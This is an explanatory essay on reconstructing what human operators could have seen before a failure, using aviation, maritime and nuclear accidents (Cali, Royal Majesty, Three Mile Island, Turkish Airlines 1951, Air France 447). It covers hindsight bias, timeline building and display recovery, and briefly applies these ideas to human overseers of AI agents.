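# Reconstructing what an operator could have seen, to test whether a failure was detectable

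## Why investigators ask what the operator could have seen

When an automated system fails under human supervision, investigators usually have to determine what the operator, the person supervising it at the time, could have noticed. They use recordings, recovered equipment, simulator runs and interviews to reconstruct what the operator had in front of them, moment by moment, and ask whether the failure was detectable from it. Much of the method was developed in aviation, but it also applies to ships, cars, power plants and hospitals, and now to the supervision of AI systems.

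Investigators are usually testing some version of the claim that "the operator should have noticed". This combines a factual claim, that the operator had a realistic chance of noticing, with a judgement about duty, which has little force if the factual claim is false. Evidence for the factual claim would be that records place a sign of the failure on a display the operator was using, that the sign was legible and stayed there long enough, that the operator had the training to interpret it, and that other competent people mostly catch it when given the same displays and workload and no hint of the outcome. Evidence against it would be a screen set to another page, an alarm that stays silent in that phase of the operation, or a sign that appeared too late for the operator to act. Proof that the operator never looked at the sign is not enough to show that they should have noticed it, because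 investigators still need to establish whether a competent person would have looked.

Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, recall that investigators of military air crashes in 1947 blamed the pilots and could show that the data needed to understand the situation had been available in the cockpit. Fitts and Jones then studied how pilots performed. They found that pilots misread instruments and worked the wrong controls relatively often, especially when busy, and traced these errors to the design of the displays and the layout of the controls. The useful remedy was a better cockpit, which nobody would have built based on the investigators' original finding.

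### The local rationality principle

Investigators who reconstruct what an operator could have seen start from the local rationality principle, which holds that what people do makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention.

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1957 that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the problems that fully rational behaviour would require it to solve. He called this bounded rationality. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) combined it with the computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that people use what they know to pursue their goals. Together, these ideas describe an operator who reasons sensibly from a small part of the evidence. The operator attends to some of the data, knows some of what is relevant, recalls only some of that under pressure,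 and may have conflicting goals. Woods and colleagues called this rationality "local" because the behaviour makes sense from the person's own point of view. Woods and Cook add that local rationality does not depend on whether the behaviour matched an outside standard such as a policy or procedure.

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, turned the idea into practical advice for investigators, with five steps for rebuilding an operator's point of view. Dekker advises them to ask why an assessment or action made sense to the person at the time. Safety bodies have since adopted the principle. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, includes it in *Systems Thinking for Safety*, a set of learning cards, and the Canada Energy Regulator, in *Local Rationality*, tells companies to apply it when they work out what led to an adverse event.

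None of this makes the action correct. Woods and colleagues describe such behaviour as "rational, though possibly erroneous", and a pilot who steers towards the wrong beacon for understandable reasons has still made an error. Dekker calls the principle an empirical regularity, but the supporting reason, that people would not otherwise have done what they did, fits any action, so no accident could count against it. It is safer to treat the principle as a premise for inquiry. An investigator who adopts it keeps looking until the action makes sense, and leaves open whether a competent colleague would have done better.

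### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was. In experiments that began with Fischhoff in 1975, participants read about an event, and some were also told how it ended, with different groups hearing different endings. Those who had heard an ending rated it as more probable than people who had heard none, even when the experimenters told them to ignore it and warned them about the effect. Woods and Cook also describe a related outcome bias. When Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) showed anaesthesiologists cases with identical care and different results, the doctors consistently rated the care as substandard where the result was bad. Hindsight bias can last. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged again after two weeks, under instructions to judge as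 if in foresight. Those whose previous judgement had been in hindsight gave the true outcome a mean probability of 63%, against 54% for those whose previous judgement had been in foresight. The bias can also differ between measures. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people's memory of their own expectations moved towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it had been went down. A reviewer therefore cannot correct for knowing the outcome by subtracting a fixed amount from a judgement.

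### The Cali crash

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official account by Colombia's Aeronautica Civil, describes the sequence of events.

The crew had planned to land on runway 01. About five minutes before impact, the controller offered them a straight-in approach to runway 19, and they agreed in an exchange lasting four seconds. The captain had already told the flight computer to go direct to Cali, which had removed the intermediate points from the map display, including Tulua, the radio beacon where the new approach began. One of the pilots then entered R, intending to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which the approach chart labelled R. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá some 132 miles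 away, and Rozo came up only if a pilot typed its full name. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending. When the pilots recognised that they were off course, they turned back to the right, towards the runway's centreline, but high ground now lay in between. The terrain warning sounded at 21:41:15, and the cockpit voice recording ends 13 seconds later.

Aeronautica Civil's report lists as a probable cause the crew's failure to break off the approach "despite numerous cues" that they should. Dekker uses the same report to illustrate three ways that knowing the outcome distorts an investigation.

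Grouping scattered remarks into a theme is the least conspicuous of these. Aeronautica Civil's report attributes several of the crew's errors to haste. It quotes the captain asking the first officer to "keep the speed up in the descent", and the first officer saying, on accepting the new runway, that they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that each remark had its own context, that a good deal happened between them, and that the investigator supplied the "hurry" that connects them. The remarks are ten and a half minutes apart. The objection is sound against the claim that a late departure from Miami drove everything that followed, but weaker against the narrower claim that the crew were rushed in the last five minutes. The report lists eight tasks that the crew had to do quickly because of the runway change, and the first officer said at the time that they would have to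 scramble.

Another distortion comes from listing what people could have done. Dekker grants that such statements help in designing countermeasures, but they do not explain why people did what they did, and they make continuous work look like a series of separate choices, each made wrongly. At Cali, for example, the crew had raised the speedbrakes, which are panels on the wings, to descend faster, and the panels stayed up during the attempt to climb away. An initial performance study suggested that if the pilots had retracted them one second into the manoeuvre, the aircraft could have been climbing 150 feet above the point where it struck. The report then moves from "could" to "should". It says that the crew "should have recognized" that the speedbrakes were out, directly after saying that they had few cues to this and that the airline had no procedure requiring retraction. Its formal findings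 attribute the oversight to the lack of cues, which is inconsistent with saying that the crew should have noticed.

Dekker also objects to judging people by rules and cues that an investigator has collected afterwards. The report faults the pilots for executing the entry "R" without verifying it and without the other pilot's agreement, as company procedure required. The case against the crew is strongest here, because the rule already existed and was meant to catch this kind of mistake. Dekker answers that people also depart from written procedure on uneventful days, so the departure alone explains little. To decide between these views, one would need to know how often crews skipped the check on flights that landed safely.

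### Available and observable data

Cues raise the same problem in a sharper form. Boeing, which built the aircraft, told the inquiry how the crew could have known that they were turning left. As Dekker quotes it, the list includes:

- the map display, "if selected", with a curved path leading away from the intended course;
- the same screen in its radio-navigation format, with the course needle displaced to the right;
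- the attitude display, showing about 16 degrees of bank;
- the heading indicators, all moving to the right;
- a pointer to the Rozo beacon, which the crew "may have" tuned.

Data are available if they physically existed somewhere the operator could in principle have reached, and observable if the operator could realistically have noticed them, given their tasks, attention and knowledge at the time. Dekker, who takes the distinction from Woods and colleagues, complains that investigators prove data were available and then assume they were observable.

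Boeing's list does not even prove that everything on it was available to the pilots. The map and the radio-navigation format are alternative settings of the same screen, and Aeronautica Civil complains that the flight recorder did not store which one each pilot had selected. Simulator tests showed that the map would have displayed a line running towards the east-northeast, but could not show that either pilot had selected the map. The bank angle and headings are more certain to have been available, because their instruments show them all the time.

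It is harder to judge whether the pilots could realistically have noticed the turn. Both were trying to find Tulua, which was by then behind them and which the computer had dropped from the display. They were also reading an unfamiliar approach chart while the captain handled the radio. On the voice recording, the first officer asks "where are we" more than two minutes before impact, and the two argue about which way to turn, so they did notice the turn at some point. It is still disputed how much earlier a competent crew would have understood it, and whether that would have left room to climb.

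The mountains are a different matter from the turn, because the map display did not show terrain. The approach chart marked high points as dots with elevations, which take time to interpret, it was dark outside, and the controller had no radar. A note on the flight plan did warn of critical terrain during the descent. Together, these made up the crew's information environment, meaning everything an operator could perceive or look up at a given moment, in the form in which it was presented. The form matters as much as the content. The crew could in principle have found the ridge on paper, but Aeronautica Civil concedes that during the descent they had nothing that could have shown it to them quickly. The FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, the American regulator's page on the crash, attributes it to human error by the crew, but also records that it led to compulsory terrain warning systems in transport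 aircraft, which changed what crews could see.

### From pilots to overseers

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as running commands or using websites. The operator of an AI agent is called an overseer. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who oversee AI systems are typically either subject experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or specialists trained to detect AI failures. An overseer's information environment is whatever the interface shows, plus anything else the overseer can open and read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that putting a human "in the loop" achieves something only if that person can independently see into the loop. It also points out that overseers have to play several roles at once, and that people tend to accept an automated system's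 suggestions even when they are wrong. A reviewer who searches an agent's stored records after a failure for the line that revealed it is in much the same position as Boeing compiling its list.

A failure counts as detectable if a competent person in the same position would have noticed it in time to act, with a stated probability. To get that far, an investigator has to follow the sign of the failure through five links:

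1. Recorded: what the surviving data show about the system at that moment, and what nobody stored.
2. Displayed: whether the sign reached a screen, a gauge or a loudspeaker, and in what form.
3. Looked at: whether the operator's attention went there, or would have gone there in competent practice.
4. Understood: whether the operator knew enough, and expected the right things, to see what the sign meant.
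5. In time to act: whether anything the operator could still do would have changed the result. At Cali the terrain warning was loud, and both pilots understood it at once, with 13 seconds of recording left.

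## Building a timeline from logs and records

Whether an operator could have noticed a failure often depends on the order of events, sometimes to within a few seconds, so investigators begin by building a timeline. This is the first of the five steps Dekker recommends for rebuilding an operator's point of view, and his handbook, *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, explains them in practical detail.

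| Step | What the investigator starts with | What the step produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lay out the events | Recordings, logs and interviews | A sequence of events in the language of the work, placed along a time axis |
| 2. Divide them into episodes | The sequence of events | Stretches of time to analyse more or less separately |
| 3. Find out how the world looked | Records of the system's state in each episode | The data available to the operator, set beside what the operator did |
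| 4. Identify goals, attention and knowledge | The available data, and the tasks normal at that stage | What the operator probably noticed, and why the behaviour made sense |
| 5. Move to psychological concepts | The account built so far | A more general explanation, with each concept tied to particular events |

Dekker keeps the steps separate so that others can check the reasoning. If an investigator hears a pilot ask where they are heading and writes down "loss of situation awareness", the investigator has jumped from the first step to the last, and nobody else can tell whether the label fits.

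### Which events to enter

The first version of the timeline uses the terms that people in the job would use. An entry would read "The second officer cut the radar range from 12 miles to 6" rather than "the second officer made a poor decision". Dekker would also leave out milder terms such as "diagnosis", which are too broad to describe what someone did. The handbook advises spacing the entries to scale, because the gaps help to show how much people had to do in the time they had.

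The handbook's running example is a short, hypothetical flight. A controller asks the crew to climb faster, and they decide to use the autopilot's vertical speed mode. The autopilot then switches to altitude hold, which keeps the aircraft level. One pilot asks what happened, and the other does not know.

Selecting vertical speed is an action on the process. Such actions do not always leave a direct record, and investigators may have to infer them from what the system did next. The automation made the change to altitude hold by itself. That change belongs on the timeline whether or not anyone noticed it, as do alarms, automatic shutdowns and automatic recoveries. The pilot's question is a shift in behaviour, which shows that the crew's understanding of the situation has just changed. Investigators record it so that they can later search the preceding moments for the cause.

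It is harder to decide how to record moments when people carried on with a plan despite contrary evidence. The handbook would include them in the timeline, but warns that they are events only in hindsight. An investigator can at least mark them differently from things that people did or machines recorded.

### Aligning the clocks

Most timelines combine records from several machines, each with its own clock or with none. When an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington in January 2025, the helicopter's flight data had no time stamps, according to AVweb's *NTSB Delayed In Altitude Verification Of Collision Aircraft*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had to work out the times by synchronising the data with other recordings.

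The usual way to align two records is to find an event that appears in both. Gregor (2013), in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation*, describes how the NTSB did this for Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Each time a pilot pressed the button to transmit by radio, the voice recorder and the flight data recorder both registered it. Investigators used several of these presses as anchor points and placed everything else by linear interpolation. If two shared events have readings x₁ and x₂ on one recorder and y₁ and y₂ on the other, an event at reading x on the first recorder belongs on the second at

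y = y₁ + (x − x₁)(y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Investigators can align two clocks using one event that appears in both records if one clock is ahead of the other by a constant amount. They need at least two such events if one clock also gains on the other. For Flight 214, the two recordings agreed to within 0.2 seconds, while the local time in the transcript is accurate only to within a second. The order of events in the cockpit was therefore more certain than the time of day they happened.

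Correcting a clock can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose one system stamps an operator's approval of an action at 14:03:10, and a separate system stamps an alert about that action at 14:03:25. The operator appears to have approved the action 15 seconds before any warning. But both systems logged the same restart earlier that day, and the alert system's timestamp for it is 40 seconds later than the other system's, so the alert system's clock is 40 seconds ahead. On the approval system's clock, the alert came at 14:02:45, 25 seconds before the approval. This order holds if the estimate of the clock error is off by less than 25 seconds.

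The operator may still have received the warning too late. If the alert waited in a queue for 30 seconds, it appeared on the screen at 14:03:15, five seconds after the approval. An event can have four times: when it happened, when a machine logged it, when the message reached the operator's equipment, and when the equipment displayed it. The operator could not have seen it before it was displayed, but many logs store only one time and do not specify which.

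The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003) describes a large-scale case of this problem. Some time stamps from that day's blackout were wrong because nobody had calibrated the clocks to the national standard, and others because the computers recording the data had fallen behind. A constant correction can fix the times from a badly set clock, but not those from a backlogged computer, because a backlog delays different entries by different amounts. The task force identified the events with reliable times and cross-checked the others against them. It needed precise times because in the seven seconds after 4:10:38 p.m., enough lines disconnected to split the grid of eastern North America in two.

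Messages can also fail to arrive. In the Washington collision, the helicopter and the jet were transmitting on different radio bands. Both crews could hear the controller but not each other, as an NTSB official explained in a briefing transcribed in Rev's *D.C. Crash Update*. The recordings that circulated online lacked the helicopter's band, so a timeline built from them would have left out everything its crew transmitted. Huber (2025), in *NTSB examines altitude, radio discrepancies in Black Hawk mid-air crash*, reported that the NTSB was also looking at controller transmissions that may have been "stepped on", meaning blocked by someone else transmitting at the same moment. A controller's recording would still contain the blocked words.

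### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to its GPS antenna had come apart the day before, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and compass heading. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which pushed the ship off its route by an average of about half a mile an hour.

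The NTSB timed the failure from the bell log, a machine at the back of the bridge that recorded course and speed using GPS data. The NTSB converted the log's times from Greenwich time. At 12:52 on 9 June, the log began to alternate between courses of 197° and 000°, although the ship's separate course recorder showed it steering 333°. The satellite signal came back briefly at 13:09 and disappeared for good at 13:11. The cruise line told the NTSB only after the accident that the odd courses came from the receiver's dead reckoning mode. The bell log therefore gives a precise time for the failure, but it is poor evidence that anyone on the bridge could have recognised the failure then.

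Dekker mentions this accident as one long enough to need dividing. The NTSB describes it watch by watch, but the officers' situation did not always change when the watch did. The evidence divides more naturally into five episodes.

The departure lasted from 12:03 to 13:11. At about 12:30, some 20 minutes before the failure, the navigator compared the GPS with Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, and found that they agreed to within about a mile. When the receiver lost the GPS signal, it gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm, and displayed the letters SOL and DR on a screen three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers sat. It also flagged its positions as invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed it to read the flag, so the warning never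 appeared on the console.

For the next 29 hours the ship crossed open ocean, and nearly everything on the bridge indicated that it was on course. The radar map showed the ship on its intended route. The officers plotted hourly positions on a paper chart, but took them from the same GPS. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate, but both now used the same speed and compass data, so they matched. The contrary evidence, the letters SOL and DR, stayed on the screen in the chart room, and all the officers testified that they had not seen them.

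Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C would not have revealed the error at first, because the navigator expected the two to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda. If the drift was steady, they were about 14 miles apart by 17:00 the next day. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00, and that the Loran-C put the ship about one mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because the Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. A careful timeline would include his testimony but not list the comparison as a fact.

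From about 18:45, outside evidence seemed to confirm the wrong position. The chief officer was expecting the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and the radar showed a target at the time, bearing and distance he expected. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from BA. He could not check by eye because of glare from the setting sun. When the master asked about the buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it, but did not mention that he had never seen it.

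The second officer took over at 20:00 and soon reduced the radar range to 6 miles, which kept Nantucket off the screen. The view outside then stopped matching the map. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and then both lookouts reported high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket. The next buoy, BB, did not appear. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The map and the GPS still showed the ship on its route, and the depth alarm stayed silent because someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero. The master visited the bridge twice during this watch, but nobody told him about the lights, and the second officer told him, falsely, that he had seen BB. The timeline therefore needs a separate line for each man's information.

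The Coast Guard recorded radio traffic from the area that evening. Between 20:42 and 20:46, two fishing boats radioed a "cruise boat" in English, and one of them gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The fishermen also told each other that the ship was in the wrong place. The tape is strong evidence of where the ship was because it does not depend on the ship's own instruments. It is much weaker evidence of what the second officer knew, because the fishermen discussed the ship's error in Portuguese, their English calls conveyed no urgency, and the NTSB could not establish whether he was listening.

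The last episode took five minutes. At about 22:20 the ship swerved, and the second officer, alarmed, switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the other radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard right turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### From the timeline to an explanation

Dekker looks for people's goals mainly in what is normal at that stage of the work, what the equipment was doing, and what colleagues were busy with. Knowledge is less straightforward, because people can know something and still fail to recall it when it matters. The officers of the Royal Majesty understood the letters SOL and DR. They had also learned on earlier voyages that a poor GPS signal made the radar map jump about, which the crew called "chopping", and usually set off the alarm. This time the map was steady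 and the alarm was silent. An officer plotting the hourly position needed only the latitude and longitude from the GPS screen.

This explains the long ocean crossing well but the last watch less well. The second officer testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the BB buoy, so he told the master he had seen it. His trust in the GPS makes this understandable, but the instructions posted on the bridge required him to notify the master if a navigation mark did not appear by the expected time, which would have given a second person a chance to notice the problem.

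The NTSB cited primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and Curry (1980) for operators who come to depend on a backup warning and stop checking the primary indication. The timeline supports this, because the primary indication was on the GPS screen for some 33 hours without any officer noticing it, and the backup alarm had usually accompanied earlier GPS trouble. The NTSB also concluded that the officers were "overly reliant" on the map display, which is harder to test because it assumes a right amount of reliance. The NTSB's standard is the traditional practice of using at least two independent sources of position. Without such a standard, the phrase would add little to the fact that the officers believed a map that was wrong.

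### Hindsight in the choice of events

Dekker criticised the Cali investigators for selecting scattered remarks to fit a theme, but the same criticism applies to his own method, because investigators who use it make their choices knowing the outcome. His handbook defines an event partly as a place where people, "with your knowledge of hindsight", could have changed what happened. It tells investigators to begin with whatever, "according to you", set the sequence in motion, and later to decide which of the system's readings influenced people's behaviour.

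Where a timeline starts can by itself change who seems responsible. The NTSB writes that the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours. This is correct only if the count starts when the ship left the pier, when the GPS was still working. Counted from the first loss of signal, the period is 33 hours and 33 minutes. That discrepancy is harmless, but a timeline starting at 20:00 on 10 June would be mostly about a second officer who disregarded his lookouts. A timeline starting in 1992, when the ship was under construction, would include an installer who did not connect the GPS receiver to an external alarm, and an autopilot whose designers never expected a GPS receiver to send estimated positions. Sometimes nobody really chooses the starting point, and the handbook notes that an investigation may in effect begin wherever the voice recording does.

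Dekker argues that no accident has a true beginning, so investigators should state where they started and why, and leave a trail that others can follow and dispute. Some do this well. The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force stated that its timeline began at about noon and focused on major transmission lines and large power plants. It warned that earlier events might have mattered, and said it still had to analyse the operators' actions, among other things. Gregor states that the Asiana recording starts at 09:22 and the transcript at 10:42, and summarises the 80 minutes in between, so a reader who suspects that something important happened then can ask for that part of the recording. The transcript has separate symbols for unintelligible words, doubtful readings and translations from Korean.

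In its Royal Majesty report, the NTSB faults the second officer for not acting when the lookouts reported a flashing red light on the port bow, which he could have identified from a chart as the buoy marking the shoal. The report's narrative of that watch should include the time of the sighting, but it does not mention the light. The buoy is visible from at least six miles in clear weather, or about 25 minutes away at the ship's speed, so the second officer may have had most of that time to act on the lookouts' report or almost none.

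Documentation lets other people rework a case. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) did their own analysis of the grounding from the NTSB's report. But they depended on what the NTSB had collected, and its access was limited because the ship grounded in international waters. The NTSB could only take part in a Coast Guard inquiry, without the power to depose witnesses or subpoena important records. It learned about the fishing boats after the hearing, where nobody had asked the second officer whether he was monitoring the radio channel.

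The critics know the outcome too, so they may find the same events significant. Stating one's choices helps guard against careless or eccentric selection, but does little against hindsight that everybody shares. Investigators can do somewhat better by selecting events according to a rule, such as including every alarm, mode change and lookout's report during the voyage, even those that led to nothing. The timeline would then also contain the lights and radar targets that the officers had dealt with correctly, and a reader could judge how much the important ones stood out.

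## Recovering what the displays showed

Logs record what the equipment was doing, but an operator usually sees only what the equipment displays. The two can differ even when nothing on the panel is broken. A screen may show one sensor's reading while the recorder stores another's, or the operator may have selected a different page. Display software also hides some values, delays others, and holds back minor messages when urgent ones fill the screen. Investigators therefore need evidence about the display as well as the system behind it.

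### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened as designed when the pressure rose but failed to close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and the core suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light for the valve showed only that a signal had gone out to close it. The operators relied on the light and believed the valve was shut.

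The light was working correctly, but it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. An investigator who establishes that the valve was open at a particular moment therefore cannot conclude that the panel showed this directly. The operators had other indications, which they did not heed, so the light does not settle whether they could have detected the leak. But they would have had to infer it from indirect signs that the light seemed to contradict.

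More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A computer printer listed the alarms, but it ran more than an hour behind, and at one point it jammed and lost some of them.

The Commission also found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel and several instruments went off scale. Much of the data for the later analysis came from a reactimeter, a recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed. Its measurements are good evidence about the reactor, but they do not prove that any instrument in the control room showed the same thing.

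### Ways to recover a display

The most direct method is image recording, either with a camera pointed at the panel or with a device that saves the picture sent to the screen. Investigators can then see what was displayed without knowing how the display software works. The images need to be sharp enough to read, cover the right instruments, and be frequent enough to catch brief changes. Even a legible image does not establish what a person in the seat could have made out.

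If nobody recorded the images, investigators can recompute the display by applying the software's rules for selecting, formatting and hiding information to the logged data. They need every input that affected the screen, including settings such as the selected page. If one is missing, they may get a range of possible displays.

Investigators can also reproduce the display by feeding the recorded data into the same model of equipment or a simulator that behaves like it. This can reveal behaviour the manuals leave out, if the software version and settings match. It cannot recover a setting that nobody recorded, such as the screen format each pilot had selected at Cali.

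### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The captain, in the left seat, was training the first officer, who was flying the aircraft from the right seat. A safety pilot sat behind them as an observer.

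According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the trouble began with one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which use radio signals to measure height above the ground. The left one gave a height of −8 feet while the aircraft was in the air, and its self-monitoring did not register a fault. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used this reading. It went into "retard flare", a mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown. The mode requires four conditions:

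- the radio height is below 27 feet;
- the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees;
- the autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed;
- the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

The false reading met the height condition. When the crew selected a rate of descent to leave 2,000 feet, the aircraft stopped holding its altitude and the throttles closed. The right-hand autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, so it kept flying the aircraft towards the runway. As the speed fell, it raised the nose further and further to stay on the glide path.

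Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), a study for the same inquiry, states that the autothrottle always takes its height from the left altimeter. The Dutch Safety Board states that it switches to the right altimeter if the left system recognises an error. The left system recognised no error on this flight, so both rules give the same result here. They would give different results if it had, so anyone recomputing a display for another flight needs to establish which rule the software follows.

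No camera recorded the cockpit. The investigators worked out most of what the displays had shown from the flight data recorder, which held about 1,100 parameters. Manufacturers tested several of the components, including the display electronics, and the investigators used a Boeing engineering simulator to reconstruct the whole approach. The table lists what the two pilots' main displays showed before the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control columns, activated.

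| Item | Captain's display (left) | First officer's display (right) | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the ground | −8 feet | Correct height | At least 2 minutes before the stick shaker |
| Autothrottle mode | RETARD | RETARD | About 95 seconds before |
| Flight director bars, which guide the pilot's steering | One bar disappeared, then the other | No loss reported | Just under 100 seconds before, and about 60 seconds before |
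| Airspeed below the selected 144 knots | Shown | Shown | 24 seconds before |
| Unusually high nose | Shown | Shown | About 15 seconds before |
| Flashing amber frame around the airspeed | Shown | Shown | 9 seconds before |

The crew may have overlooked the word RETARD for a minute and a half because two of the 737's autothrottle modes are displayed that way. In the harmless one, retard descent, the throttles close for a descent and the autothrottle then goes back to protecting the speed. In retard flare, the autothrottle doesn't protect the speed, and it pulls the throttles back if a pilot pushes them forward and lets go. Dekker notes that the autothrottle had gone into a retard mode about five minutes earlier, when the first officer chose an ordinary descent setting, so the display was now showing an unfamiliar condition under a word the crew already knew.

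A pilot who knew the system well could still have recognised that something was wrong. The setting the crew had just selected normally produces a different message, MCP SPD, which means the autothrottle is holding the selected speed. Dekker thinks a pilot on his 17th flight in a 737 was unlikely to recall this. That argument is reasonable for the first officer but weaker for the captain, who had almost 11,000 hours on the type.

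At first, the aircraft's behaviour gave the crew little reason to question the message. Air traffic control had lined them up above the glide path, so they had to lose height and speed together, which requires idle thrust. For about 70 seconds the automation did what they wanted. After that, they would have had to notice that the throttles had stayed closed when they should have opened. Dekker points out that people find it hard to notice when something fails to happen, especially if they have no reason to expect the failure.

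Other crews caught the same kind of fault. The aircraft had had two similar incidents in the two days before the crash, and both crews switched off the autothrottle and at least one autopilot and continued safely. The Dutch Safety Board also learned of four similar incidents on other flights, but in those the aircraft was already on the glide path in a stable approach, where closed throttles would have looked wrong much sooner. Those crews' success shows that pilots could detect the fault, but not how easily this crew could have detected it.

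The last 24 seconds are harder to explain. The speed was then below the value the crew had selected, both displays showed it, and a pilot could see that it was too low without understanding the altimeter. The crew were working through the landing checklist, which drew their attention to levers and lights elsewhere in the cockpit. The display may also have made the falling speed harder to notice. It showed airspeed on a moving vertical scale, and the Dutch Safety Board cites research indicating that this is harder to read at a glance than a needle on a round dial. Even so, the Board found no clear explanation for why three pilots missed the falling speed.

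An earlier check could have ended the approach even if nobody had diagnosed the fault. The airline's procedures required the captain to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable at 1,000 feet. When he called out that height, 43 seconds before the stick shaker, the flaps were not fully out, the engines were at idle and the checklist was unfinished. The airspeed was also above the limit, by about one knot on Dekker's figures. The crew could see all of this. The Dutch Safety Board concludes that the captain should have gone around, but it acknowledges research in which many crews landed from approaches that did not fully meet the criteria.

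The reconstruction does not establish whether the captain noticed the false altitude reading earlier in the descent. A landing gear warning sounded several times for no apparent reason, and between two of these warnings he said "radio altimeter". The recorded data show that his display read −8 feet during the warnings, but not what it read when he spoke. Dekker suggests that the false reading may have prompted the remark, which is plausible but still an inference. The two reports also differ on the length of the next warning, which was about half a minute according to Dekker and two seconds according to the Dutch Safety Board.

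### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had then put the aircraft into a stall. After the flight recorders had spent 23 months under the sea, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, could still use them to reconstruct almost all of the aircraft's movements, but they held only part of what the pilots saw.

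The data recorder stored the airspeed from the left pilot's display. If that speed became invalid, the recorder stored the speed from the right display instead, without marking the change. Otherwise it did not store the airspeed from the right side, where the pilot flying was sitting.

The BEA had to infer that speed from failure messages in the flight computers' memories, maintenance messages sent during the flight, and the recorded data. These showed that the right-hand probe began to freeze between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05 and had cleared for good by 2:10:46 at the latest. The probe must also have cleared at least once in between, but the BEA could not tell for how long. The BEA therefore worked out two histories, one with the probe blocked for as long as possible and one with it blocked as briefly as possible, and did not choose between them. The right-hand display could also have taken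 its speed from another source, depending on the position of a switch. The BEA concluded that the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54, and the right display for at most 61.

The flight director bars were harder still to reconstruct. The recorder stored whether they were visible but not where they were, so the BEA recalculated their position from the autopilot's modes and the aircraft's movements. For some periods it could determine their position closely, and for others it could establish only one limit. The recorder also registered the loss of the right-hand flight director at 2:10:05, but the bars stayed on the right-hand display, because when one computer cannot work out the guidance, the software shows the other computer's guidance on both sides.

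The bars may help explain why the pilot flying raised the nose during a stall warning, when pilots are supposed to lower it. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51, and for most of that time the bars were visible in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA listed this guidance as something that may have led the crew to think their actions were appropriate. The recalculation does not prove that the pilot was following the bars, but without it nobody would have known that they may have influenced him.

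The BEA also recomputed the screen that lists failures. It has room for seven lines, and the crew can clear messages to make room for others. The recorders did not show whether the crew had cleared any, and nobody mentioned clearing them, so the BEA assumed they had not. None of the messages identified the airspeed problem, although the computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent.

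Sound was easier to recover because the voice recorder had stored it directly. The voice recorder captured the stall warning sounding twice just after the autopilot disconnected, for 0.9 seconds and 0.4 seconds. The data recorder also sampled this warning, but too infrequently to register either sounding.

Investigators can also use voice recordings to check a recomputed display. Airbus recalculated the maximum altitude that the flight computer would have recommended to the crew, and the result peaked briefly at 37,500 feet at about 1:50. At 1:52, one pilot said the figure had moved to "three seventy-five", the same altitude in hundreds of feet. This match is good evidence that the calculation was right, though it does not validate all the others.

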